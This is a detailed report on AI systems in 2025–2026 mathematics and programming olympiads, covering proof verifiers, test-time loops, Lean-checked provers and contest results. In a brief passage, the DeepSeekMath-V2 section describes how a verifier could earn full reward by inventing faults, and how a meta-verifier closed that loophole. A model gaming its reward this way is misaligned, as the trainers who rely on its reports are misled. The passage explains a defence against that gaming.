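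Altman's forecast in February that OpenAI might "hit number one" in competitive programming by the end of the year is harder to judge. The ICPC result meets it if first place in one major contest is enough. But the ICPC is for university teams, and it excludes most of the professionals at the top of the Codeforces ratings. OpenAI came second in Tokyo, where it faced some of the world's best individual programmers, and five schoolchildren beat it at the IOI. It also didn't publish a first-place rating. After the ICPC, one Codeforces user offered to bet $100 that within a year an AI would beat tourist, the leading human, in three out of ten top-division rounds, which suggests the user didn't think AI was already the best programmer in the world. Altman's forecast was close, and he was right to say "maybe".

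Pachocki (2025) wrote that OpenAI's models now ranked among the top humans when given well-specified questions and about five hours, and that the next challenge was open-ended problems over much longer periods. According to The Decoder, Rohaninejad said after the ICPC that the next frontier, and the true milestone, was discovering new knowledge.

Not everyone expected success in contests to lead to mathematical discoveries. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the mathematicians there. But Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's IMO model, wouldn't have been surprised to see models deriving new theorems within a year.

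### The Putnam

The last big contest of the year was the Putnam on 6 December. In July Nat McAleese, an AI researcher, had bet that it would be the next contest AI mastered. The startup Axiom Math gave the problems to AxiomProver, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, so its answers were marked automatically. AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems within the exam's six hours and the other four over the following days.

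AxiomProver's eight complete proofs are worth 80 points, while the median human score was 2. The best student scored 110, more than AxiomProver earned within the time limit. With several more days, it solved every problem, which no student did in the exam, but extra days were the first item on Tao's list.

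## How models came to write and check proofs

Lean could check AxiomProver's proofs, but the language models that reached gold at the 2025 IMO wrote theirs in prose, and their makers published little about the training. Over the following year, other groups developed their own methods and published them in detail.

### Why a right answer is not enough

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check, which is easy to build for a numerical answer but not for a proof in prose. Training on final answers alone doesn't teach a model to judge proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often accept wrong proofs as valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

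A model can be good at finding answers and very bad at proving them. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started from a model that scored 69% on olympiad questions with short answers. The same model scored 6% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind.

### A loop around an ordinary model

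The earliest of these published methods, from July 2025, involved no training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of prompts. The model first wrote a solution, with instructions to prioritise rigour over reaching an answer. At this stage it nearly always used all 32,768 of its thinking tokens (word fragments), which are too few for a typical IMO problem. The next prompt returned the draft for improvement, with a new token allowance.

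The same model then grades the solution, listing every fault without fixing any. It classes each as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the proof is incomplete. The model uses this list to revise its solution, and the cycle repeats. The program accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, as did Grok 4 and GPT-5 in later runs. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had tried a simpler method in which a model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one. Gemini earned 31.6% of the marks that way and GPT-5 earned 38.1%, compared with the 83% that five solved problems are worth.

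The comparison isn't quite fair, because Huang and Yang ran their loop an unstated number of times. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 also relied on hints to use induction and coordinates, although the loop later solved both without hints, using more computation. MathArena independently ran a cleaner test, using their code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after they had published it. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the loop, it scored 94.5%, enough for third place.

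The loop failed on Problem 6 of the IMO with all three models. Gemini's answer was 4,048 tiles, the number needed when the uncovered squares lie along the diagonal. Its proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares.

### What repeated attempts can and can't do

If a model writes a correct proof in 5% of its attempts, 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of including at least one. But the system still has to find that proof among dozens of wrong ones.

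If a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones, and 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it will accept 45 correct proofs and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. About 30% of the proofs it accepts will therefore be wrong.

A system that makes up to 50 attempts and submits the first accepted proof will be right about 68% of the time. With 500 attempts, this rises only to 70%, because later attempts yield the same proportion of right and wrong acceptances, so the verifier's quality sets the limit. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in 200 is correct, 82% of the proofs the same verifier accepts would be wrong.

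Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a limit in short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked them with a much fuller set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but were wrong. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computation. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

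Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either, because the vote is likely to miss a correct answer that appears rarely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions, and for many of the questions, correct answers were rare.

Checking each proof several times helps if the verifier's mistakes are independent. Five checks would pass 0.9⁵, or 59%, of correct proofs and about three in a billion wrong ones. But some wrong proofs may get past the same verifier every time. If one in 200 wrong proofs does, 14% of the proofs that pass five checks are wrong. More checks would increase that share, because they would reject more correct proofs while these wrong ones kept passing.

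### Training the checker

DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier as well as a proof writer. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score without seeing a reference solution. If the experts gave a score s and the verifier gave s′, its reward was

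1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The developers closed this loophole by training a "meta-verifier" to rate whether the reported faults were real, and multiplying the verifier's reward by that rating. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

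0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A wrong proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and 0 if the model presents it as perfect. This scoring addresses the overconfidence that Petrov and colleagues had seen in models' answers to USAMO problems.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The developers began to label new proofs automatically by running the verifier many times and having the meta-verifier confirm any faults. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if the system consistently misses some kind of error, it will label proofs containing that error as correct and train on them.

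For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then rewrites the best proofs to fix the faults it found, stopping after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. It solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the results, but the problems had been public for months. On shortlisted problems for the 2024 IMO, the model's average score rose substantially when the developers allowed more rewrites, but those scores came from its own verifier.

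### SU-01

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, so other groups could use it to mark proofs. In May 2026, Li and colleagues described SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which it uses about three billion at a time. They first trained it to imitate 338,000 worked examples from a larger DeepSeek model, including some of checking and repairing proofs. They then used reinforcement learning, first on 8,967 problems with checkable answers and then with DeepSeekMath-V2 marking whole proofs as right or wrong.

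In the proof-marking stage, the model had to repair one of its own failed proofs in about a fifth of the training prompts. The program also stored rare successes on hard problems and reused them. Reinforcement learning took only 200 steps in all. The percentages below show what each stage added.

| Stage | Short-answer problems | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
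| After imitation | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| With a test-time loop | not reported | 91.0 | 49.5 |

Once the model had learned from examples how to write proofs, rewarding its answers improved its proofs too. Rewarding the proofs themselves then made little difference except on the advanced problems.

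SU-01's test-time loop follows Huang and Yang's. It accepts a proof after it passes five consecutive checks and allows up to 30 rounds in each of ten runs. With the loop, SU-01's score rose from 21 to 35 on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO, where 35 was also the best score among 340 human contestants. The size of these gains is uncertain because human experts graded the loop's proofs, while an automatic system graded the single attempts.

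### NVIDIA's recipe, tested in a live contest

NVIDIA's system officially took part in the 2026 IMO, and the contest's graders marked its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) describes two specialist versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One was trained to imitate 414,890 examples from another DeepSeek model, more than half of which showed how to mark a proof. The other was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one to three of four attempts. Its reward was modelled on DeepSeekMath-V2's but left out the part for self-assessment.

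For each contest problem, the public model and the two specialists together wrote 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies. Each specialist judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If none passed, the system sent back up to 16 of the best proofs with their critiques for another 192 attempts, for up to eight rounds. It then used a separate set of judgements to choose among the finalists.

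The system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It solved four of the six problems and earned one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The run used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 hours of GPU time. The system found all six submitted proofs within the first 100 minutes of each four-and-a-half-hour session.

On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, the reinforcement-learning specialist scored 180 with the full loop. Choosing its best proof from the first round alone, in a slightly different set-up, gave 135. The public model, with no special training, scored 162 with the loop, and all three versions together scored 188. Three models from other companies marked the proofs.

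Doubling the specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score only from 135 to 139, but using about the same number of tokens on the other specialist's attempts instead raised it to 159. The earlier calculation assumed that attempts were independent, but a model that misses the key idea once will often miss it again.

Moshkov and colleagues also measured how often their verifiers were wrong, on 300 mostly difficult proofs.

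| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, 8 of 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Rejecting four out of five correct proofs can do less harm than accepting a wrong one, because a rejected proof can still be refined or submitted at the end, while a wrong proof that passes can end the search.

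One worthless proof passed even the strictest rule. It relied on a false claim of symmetry between columns, and a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong, but the three versions gave it full marks in all 24 judgements. SU-01 had failed on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO because of a similar mistake.

At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's verifier estimated a score of about 32, as did the outside models that marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, so the checkers were least reliable on the hardest problems, where accurate checking is most needed.

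### When Lean does the checking

In the earlier example, a verifier that accepted 90% of correct proofs and no wrong ones would produce a correct proof within 50 attempts about 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With 500 attempts, success would be almost certain. A proof checker such as Lean makes this kind of verification possible, so extra computation keeps raising the chance of success as long as the model has some chance of finding a proof.

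ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses Lean for training and testing. Its training problems came from public collections and from textbooks that the developers translated into Lean. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the complete proof and −1 if not. During training, the success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 to 10.

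For a hard problem, a language model first writes a proof in prose. Another model turns it into a Lean outline of lemmas, smaller statements that together imply the theorem. The Lean prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system breaks that lemma into smaller ones in the same way.

The prover alone solved 359 of 660 past Putnam problems, or 54%, and the full system solved 88%. On 100 problems at the level of doctoral exams or harder, the outlines raised the number solved from 10 to 33. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, which is three hours more than students get. The open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

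Writing formal proofs used to take far more computation than writing proofs in prose. ByteDance reports that AlphaProof solved 56% of a set of Putnam problems using about 500 days of processor time per problem. Seed-Prover narrowed the gap by using prose to find ideas and Lean to check the details.

Mistranslated questions remain a risk even with Lean. ByteDance's developers found serious translation errors in a benchmark of combinatorics problems and had to remove several mistranslated questions from a set of problems posed by Paul Erdős.

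### What small models show about the contests

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed unreleased models to reach gold. Less than a year later, SU-01 matched their 35 points with a model small enough for a university group to run. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller model, with four billion parameters, trained on about 5,000 problems. During training, a small model graded each proof using marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro.

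QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench with a single attempt and 57% with a scaffold, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. The scaffold writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new proofs, and picks a winner by comparing pairs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) notes that the scaffold uses about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

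One interpretation is that contests were easier than they looked, because most olympiad problems can be solved with a limited set of techniques that a small model can learn. SU-01's solutions give this some support. The model was good at turning problems into coordinates, complex numbers or modular arithmetic, but weaker at keeping track of complicated combinatorial structures.

But the small models relied on larger ones to learn the skill. SU-01 imitated a larger DeepSeek model and used DeepSeekMath-V2 as its grader, and QED-Nano learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. Their success shows that copying the skill from a large model takes little compute, but not that discovering it would. Models can also still reach a gold-medal score without solving some of the hardest problems. SU-01 solved Problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 USAMO, an impressive result for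 its size, but it failed on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, and NVIDIA's much larger system earned only two points on the two hardest problems of 2026.

### General reasoning or contest technique

Researchers test whether contest training helps with anything else by training a model only on mathematics and then giving it other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another with reinforcement learning on final answers. The table gives the percentage scores.

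| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. The starting model had not yet had the usual training in answering questions, so some of the gains may come from learning to work at length and finish with a usable answer, rather than from better reasoning. This may partly explain the jump from 10.7% to 65.4% in planning.

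Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training on mathematics alone raised a model's programming score from 64.6 to 68.6 and its science score from 60.4 to 61.3. Training on code alone helped with programming but slightly lowered the other scores. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that gains in mathematics carried over to other mathematics tests but much less to code, science and logic. The largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on.

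SU-01's score on olympiad chemistry problems rose from 57.5% to 69.4% after reinforcement learning on only mathematics and physics, while its biology score fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.0%. The chemistry gain can't be credited to mathematics and physics alone, because the examples SU-01 had earlier learned to imitate included general science and programming.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes training Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The effect of mathematical training on other tasks therefore depends on the model as well as the training material.

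Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in which approaches a model tends to choose. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model's 16 answers used three methods before training, but all 16 used binary search afterwards. The model improves at new tasks that suit the approach it favours and gets worse at those that need an approach training has made rarer.

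The same effect can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it solves even once in many attempts. On the 2024 AIME, training raised Qwen's success rate on single attempts, but the trained model solved fewer of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, however, a planning task that the untrained model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51% after training. For an open problem, one correct proof among thousands of attempts is enough, so solving it at least once matters more than the average success rate.

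Training did more than narrow the model's choice of approaches. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that those approaches were new, since the untrained model may just have used them rarely.

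## The contests of 2026

Researchers had tested most of these methods on problems that were already public. In July and August 2026, AI systems attempted new problems at AtCoder's finals in Tokyo, the IMO in Shanghai and the IOI in Tashkent. At each contest, at least one system matched or beat the best human score.

### Two wins in Tokyo

OpenAI sponsored AtCoder's World Tour Finals and entered a system in an exhibition match against the twelve human finalists in each division. A finalist who came first and beat the system would have won 1.6 million yen in total, more than three times the top prize in the 2025 heuristic final. The finalists disagreed about their chances. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the event, while ksun48, in the algorithm division, hoped to "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (AtCoder, 2026).

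The heuristic final came first and lasted two days. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans succeed, but OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the human contestants, said Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 winner. The contest has no maximum score, so a lead in points is hard to interpret. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's result, though he stressed that this was difficult to predict. AtCoder bases the final ranking on inputs not used for the provisional standings, so the system can't have won by tuning its program to the scores it saw during the contest.

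The human field was not quite the strongest possible, because the twelve finalists held places 2 to 13 in the qualifying ranking and Dębiak wasn't among them. But if the system's lead was equivalent to days of work, one more strong finalist would hardly have changed the result. AI was also already good at such problems. Sakana AI's agent had won its December 2025 contest with a better method than the one the setters had in mind.

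The algorithm final the next day was a bigger step, because OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter that division in 2025. The system solved all five problems within the seven hours and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved Problem C or Problem E.

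AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives 900 points each for A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. The best human, who finished second, scored 4,300, which is only possible by solving A, B and either D or E. It must have been D, so the runner-up solved D but not C, although C was worth 1,000 points less. The system solved C in under an hour and needed about three hours for D, after several failed attempts. Some of the difference may come from the system's ability to work on all the problems at once.

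Borys Minaiev, an ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the livestream that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. He said it combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small scaffold for using more computation. It had no internet access. Six months earlier, he said, OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems. Dębiak thought the slow solution to D was a sign of progress, because AI used to find an answer quickly or not at all.

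With these two results, the first prediction came true for programming. The problems were new, and AtCoder's tests judged the programs. The system worked within the contestants' time limit and solved two problems that none of them solved. OpenAI's sponsorship gave it no obvious advantage in a contest marked by computer, but the system had far more hardware than a person at a desk. If Altman's "number one" meant beating the best individual programmers in a contest, that happened about seven months after his deadline.

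### Full marks at the IMO

The IMO gave AI companies the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and set a time limit for submissions. The companies could not help their systems during the test, and sent the solutions to the organisers for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

Within days of the contest, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores of 42. Huawei used a system called Celia, and Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as RedNote, used dots-note-3.0. Seven human contestants also scored 42. Full marks required a complete proof for Problem 3, the game of cutting and sharing a stick. Even the American team, which came second, earned only 27 of a possible 42 points on that problem, according to the IMO.

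Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three related models and that the company planned to release it. As DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out, the score belongs to a branch of the model inside a purpose-built scaffold, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Downloading the published model would therefore not give readers the whole system that earned full marks.

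NVIDIA's system, which the IMO also graded, scored 30. Its developers let it keep running after the deadline to see whether it only needed more time. After 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching, it had a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven instead of one. Moshkov and colleagues report that its solution to Problem 3 did not improve.

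Other perfect scores came from private tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems and wrote on LinkedIn that all of them had scored 42. Three were general models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Das put the cost of each at $20 to $51. The fourth system was Axiom Math's AxiomProver, which solved all six problems in Lean.

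Das reported these scores himself, and The Standard names no grader for the proofs. This matters most for the three general models, because an unofficial mark can be too generous, as NVIDIA's was on Problems 3 and 6. AxiomProver's result depends less on a grader because Lean checked its proofs.

Cheaper models did worse, at least in a test by the company that makes the coding agent Cline. Alongside the other results, the table includes some from that test, reported in Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026).

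| System | Score out of 42 | Source of the score | Cost or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Official grading | Not reported |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, with scaffold | 42 | Official grading | Not reported |
| NVIDIA's system | 30 | Official grading | 4,800 GPU-hours |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 42 each | Das's private test | $20 to $51 each |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | Cline's private test | $2.39 |
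| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | Cline's private test | $0.23 |

The small Qwen model matched the median human score of 16 for 23 cents, but its points were spread differently across the problems. It got two points on Problem 4, where the median contestant got full marks, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, where the median contestant got none.

The difference in cost also suggests that a stronger model can replace a lot of search. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, NVIDIA's run would cost about $14,400, hundreds of times as much as the runs Das described. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA's figure is an estimate of what the hardware would cost to rent, while Das's is the price a customer pays.

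### NVIDIA at the IOI

NVIDIA did better in programming. During the IOI in August, another of its teams ran a system on the same problems, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant, Xu Qiwen of Nanjing Foreign Language School, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The cutoff for gold was 361.12. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues say they believe no AI system had previously outscored the top human on any IOI problem set.

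The system had the same time limit as the contestants and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. It could run code but not use the internet, and it finished before the problems became public, which rules out contamination. But it wasn't an official entrant and nobody from the IOI supervised it, so outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's account of the conditions.

### How the models learned

Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, mostly from the past two decades of regional and international contests. An automated pipeline packaged each problem with its tests and reference solutions. It then checked that the tests accepted known correct solutions and rejected known incorrect ones, because a faulty test would train a model incorrectly.

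They trained two models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 550 billion. Both first learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, including examples in which DeepSeek's model improved an earlier attempt. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that earned full credit and 0 otherwise. The table shows average scores on the 2025 IOI, where a gold medal required at least 438.3 points. All rows except the last are for single attempts.

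| Stage | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 130 | 273 |
| After imitation | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not done |
| With GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |

Reinforcement learning added only 11 points. One likely reason is that the method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all 16 fail or all succeed. Another is that an attempt could run to about 255,000 tokens and then receive a single 0, with no indication of where it went wrong. Reinforcement learning without any imitation raised the small model's score from 130 to about 149, so having a good teacher mattered much more.

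### GenCorrect

Most of the remaining gain came from GenCorrect, a loop that writes programs, submits a few of them and uses the judges' scores to write better ones. It runs for five rounds of ten submissions, which uses up the IOI's limit of 50.

In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards any that don't compile. It then picks ten that differ from one another. If C is the set of programs chosen so far, and sim(c, z) measures how similar programs c and z are, the next choice is the program c with the largest value of

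min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)].

Suppose the system has chosen program A, whose similarity is 0.95 to program B and 0.4 to program D. Their distances from A are 0.05 and 0.6, so the system chooses D next. After choosing ten programs, it groups every program with the most similar of the ten and submits the most promising program from each group.

GenCorrect spreads its submissions more widely than AlphaCode did, because it can learn from the ones that fail. A task about road networks, for example, might award 20 points for networks that form a single line, 30 for small networks and 50 for large ones. If one program handles only the lines and another only the small networks, the system records subtask scores of 20, 30 and 0. In the next round, the model receives those scores and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve the solved subtasks, help with the missing one and keep some variety.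 The model can then concentrate on the remaining 50 points.

On the 2025 problems, GenCorrect raised the large model's average score from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five. Submitting 200 separately written programs per problem, with no selection, would have earned about the same, 505. By contrast, OpenAI's system at the 2024 IOI scored far below what its own programs could have earned. GenCorrect closes that gap partly by writing more programs over its five rounds and partly by using the judges' scores.

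But it depends on partial credit. On the 2025 ICPC problems, which judges only accept or reject, the large model went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suspect that a rejection alone gives the model too little information. A researcher working on an open problem usually gets even less feedback, because no one scores a proof that covers only the easy cases.

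### The live run

For the 2026 contest the team used only the large model and changed its teacher to GLM-5.2, which scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 2025 IOI and wrote shorter solutions. The new teacher raised the large model's single-attempt score from 304 to about 356.

They then stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made it write 3.7 times as fast but lost most of that gain, lowering its score to about 317. This helps when a system can make many attempts. If 1% of attempts solve a hard subtask, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a solution. If the success rate falls to 0.9% but the system can make 370 attempts in the same time, the chance rises to 96%.

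In the last round, the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. To choose the final ten, it had the model write generators for test inputs, ran every program on 100 valid inputs, and ranked the results with a scoring script the model had also written. The run used 760 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs at its peak.

These changes may not have mattered much. After the contest, the team ran the ordinary version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live result was within the normal range. The system is probably better than the best contestant on average, but its win was not assured, since the lowest of the five scores was below Xu's 498.27. Ficek and colleagues also caution that a contestant has far less computing power.

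### What remains unsolved

AI has solved every problem from the 2026 IMO. In programming, NVIDIA's system fell 64.6 points short of a full score at the IOI, but its underlying model was not the strongest open one, so its score doesn't show the limit of what AI could do. OpenAI's 12 out of 12 in Baku is still the latest result at the ICPC finals, since the Dubai finals are not due until April 2027.

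Some of the hardest new problems now appear in ordinary online rounds. On 21 November 2026, 519 people entered a two-hour Codeforces round for highly rated contestants. Only the winner, rated 3659, solved the last problem, after almost 110 minutes. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes how testers gave the same problem five days later to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, neither of which had internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half.

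The problem is a game in which each player has pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player may use a piece to attack one of the opponent's, which removes the smaller of the two, or both if they are equal. A player with no pieces left loses. Both models found that the program should first compare the largest piece on each side. If Alice has a 3 and Bob has nothing above 2, Bob can never remove the 3, so Alice wins. If the largest pieces are equal, the player with more of them wins, since the other player can at best trade them one for one. The program needs a finer analysis only when these numbers are also equal.

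The testers compared both programs with a slow, exhaustive one on 10,000 small games and found no errors. They didn't submit the programs to Codeforces, whose tests might have caught a program that was too slow or failed on large games. The models also had one problem to solve, while the contestants had seven. Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools in its first run and, instead of a solution, replied with a command to write and run a brute-force program, apparently to test its guess before going further.

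When several systems get full marks, the score can no longer rank them. It is also weak evidence of reliability. If the problems are independent, a system that solves each olympiad problem with probability 0.9 will solve all six about 53% of the time, while one that solves each with probability 0.999 will do so more than 99% of the time. A single perfect score of 42 isn't enough to distinguish them, especially when companies can choose whether to announce a result. The systems still differ in time, cost and the amount of scaffolding they need.

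Organisers have mostly responded by making separate arrangements for AI. AtCoder staged an exhibition match, then gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. The IMO grades companies' proofs but withholds the problems from them until the contestants have finished. The human finalists in Tokyo lost even though the organisers had set a problem that favoured people, as Zheng and colleagues had suspected other contests of doing.

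## From contest problems to research problems, May 2025 to August 2026

The perfect scores of 2026 settled the forecast about contests, but sceptics had long argued that contest skill wouldn't lead to new mathematics. They reasoned that contestants are given a problem and know it has a short solution that uses a limited stock of techniques. Researchers can't count on any of this, so a system could win every olympiad and still be of little help to mathematicians.

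The premises are true of contests, but the conclusion follows only if AI systems need those conditions. In May 2025, these systems began working on problems that lacked at least one of the conditions.

### AlphaEvolve

That month Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which searches for better answers to problems whose best answer is unknown. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that gives each output a numerical score. A Gemini model receives some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code. The system runs the changed program, scores its output and stores the program if it is promising, so the model can build on it later. After many rounds, the best program may be very different from the first.

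One early result concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table it is six. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. To check it, a computer only has to confirm that none of the 175,528 pairs of balls overlap.

By November 2025, researchers had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, according to *AI and Math State of the Art*, which classifies the method as a search for constructions, not theorem proving. An arrangement of 593 balls, for example, doesn't show whether 594 would fit. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's new lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers, described in *What did Paul Erdos quip about aliens and R(6,6)* (2026), leave open whether the true values are higher. The system didn't need a known solution,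 but it did need a score that improves gradually, much as NVIDIA's GenCorrect needed partial credit at the IOI.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the test on which o3 had scored 25% in December 2024, uses problems with known answers, but they can demand specialist knowledge and long work. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). The model may run Python and submits a short program that returns the answer, so nobody marks its reasoning.

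GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in October 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By mid-2026, the best models had solved most of the set.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
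| GPT-5.5 | About 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |

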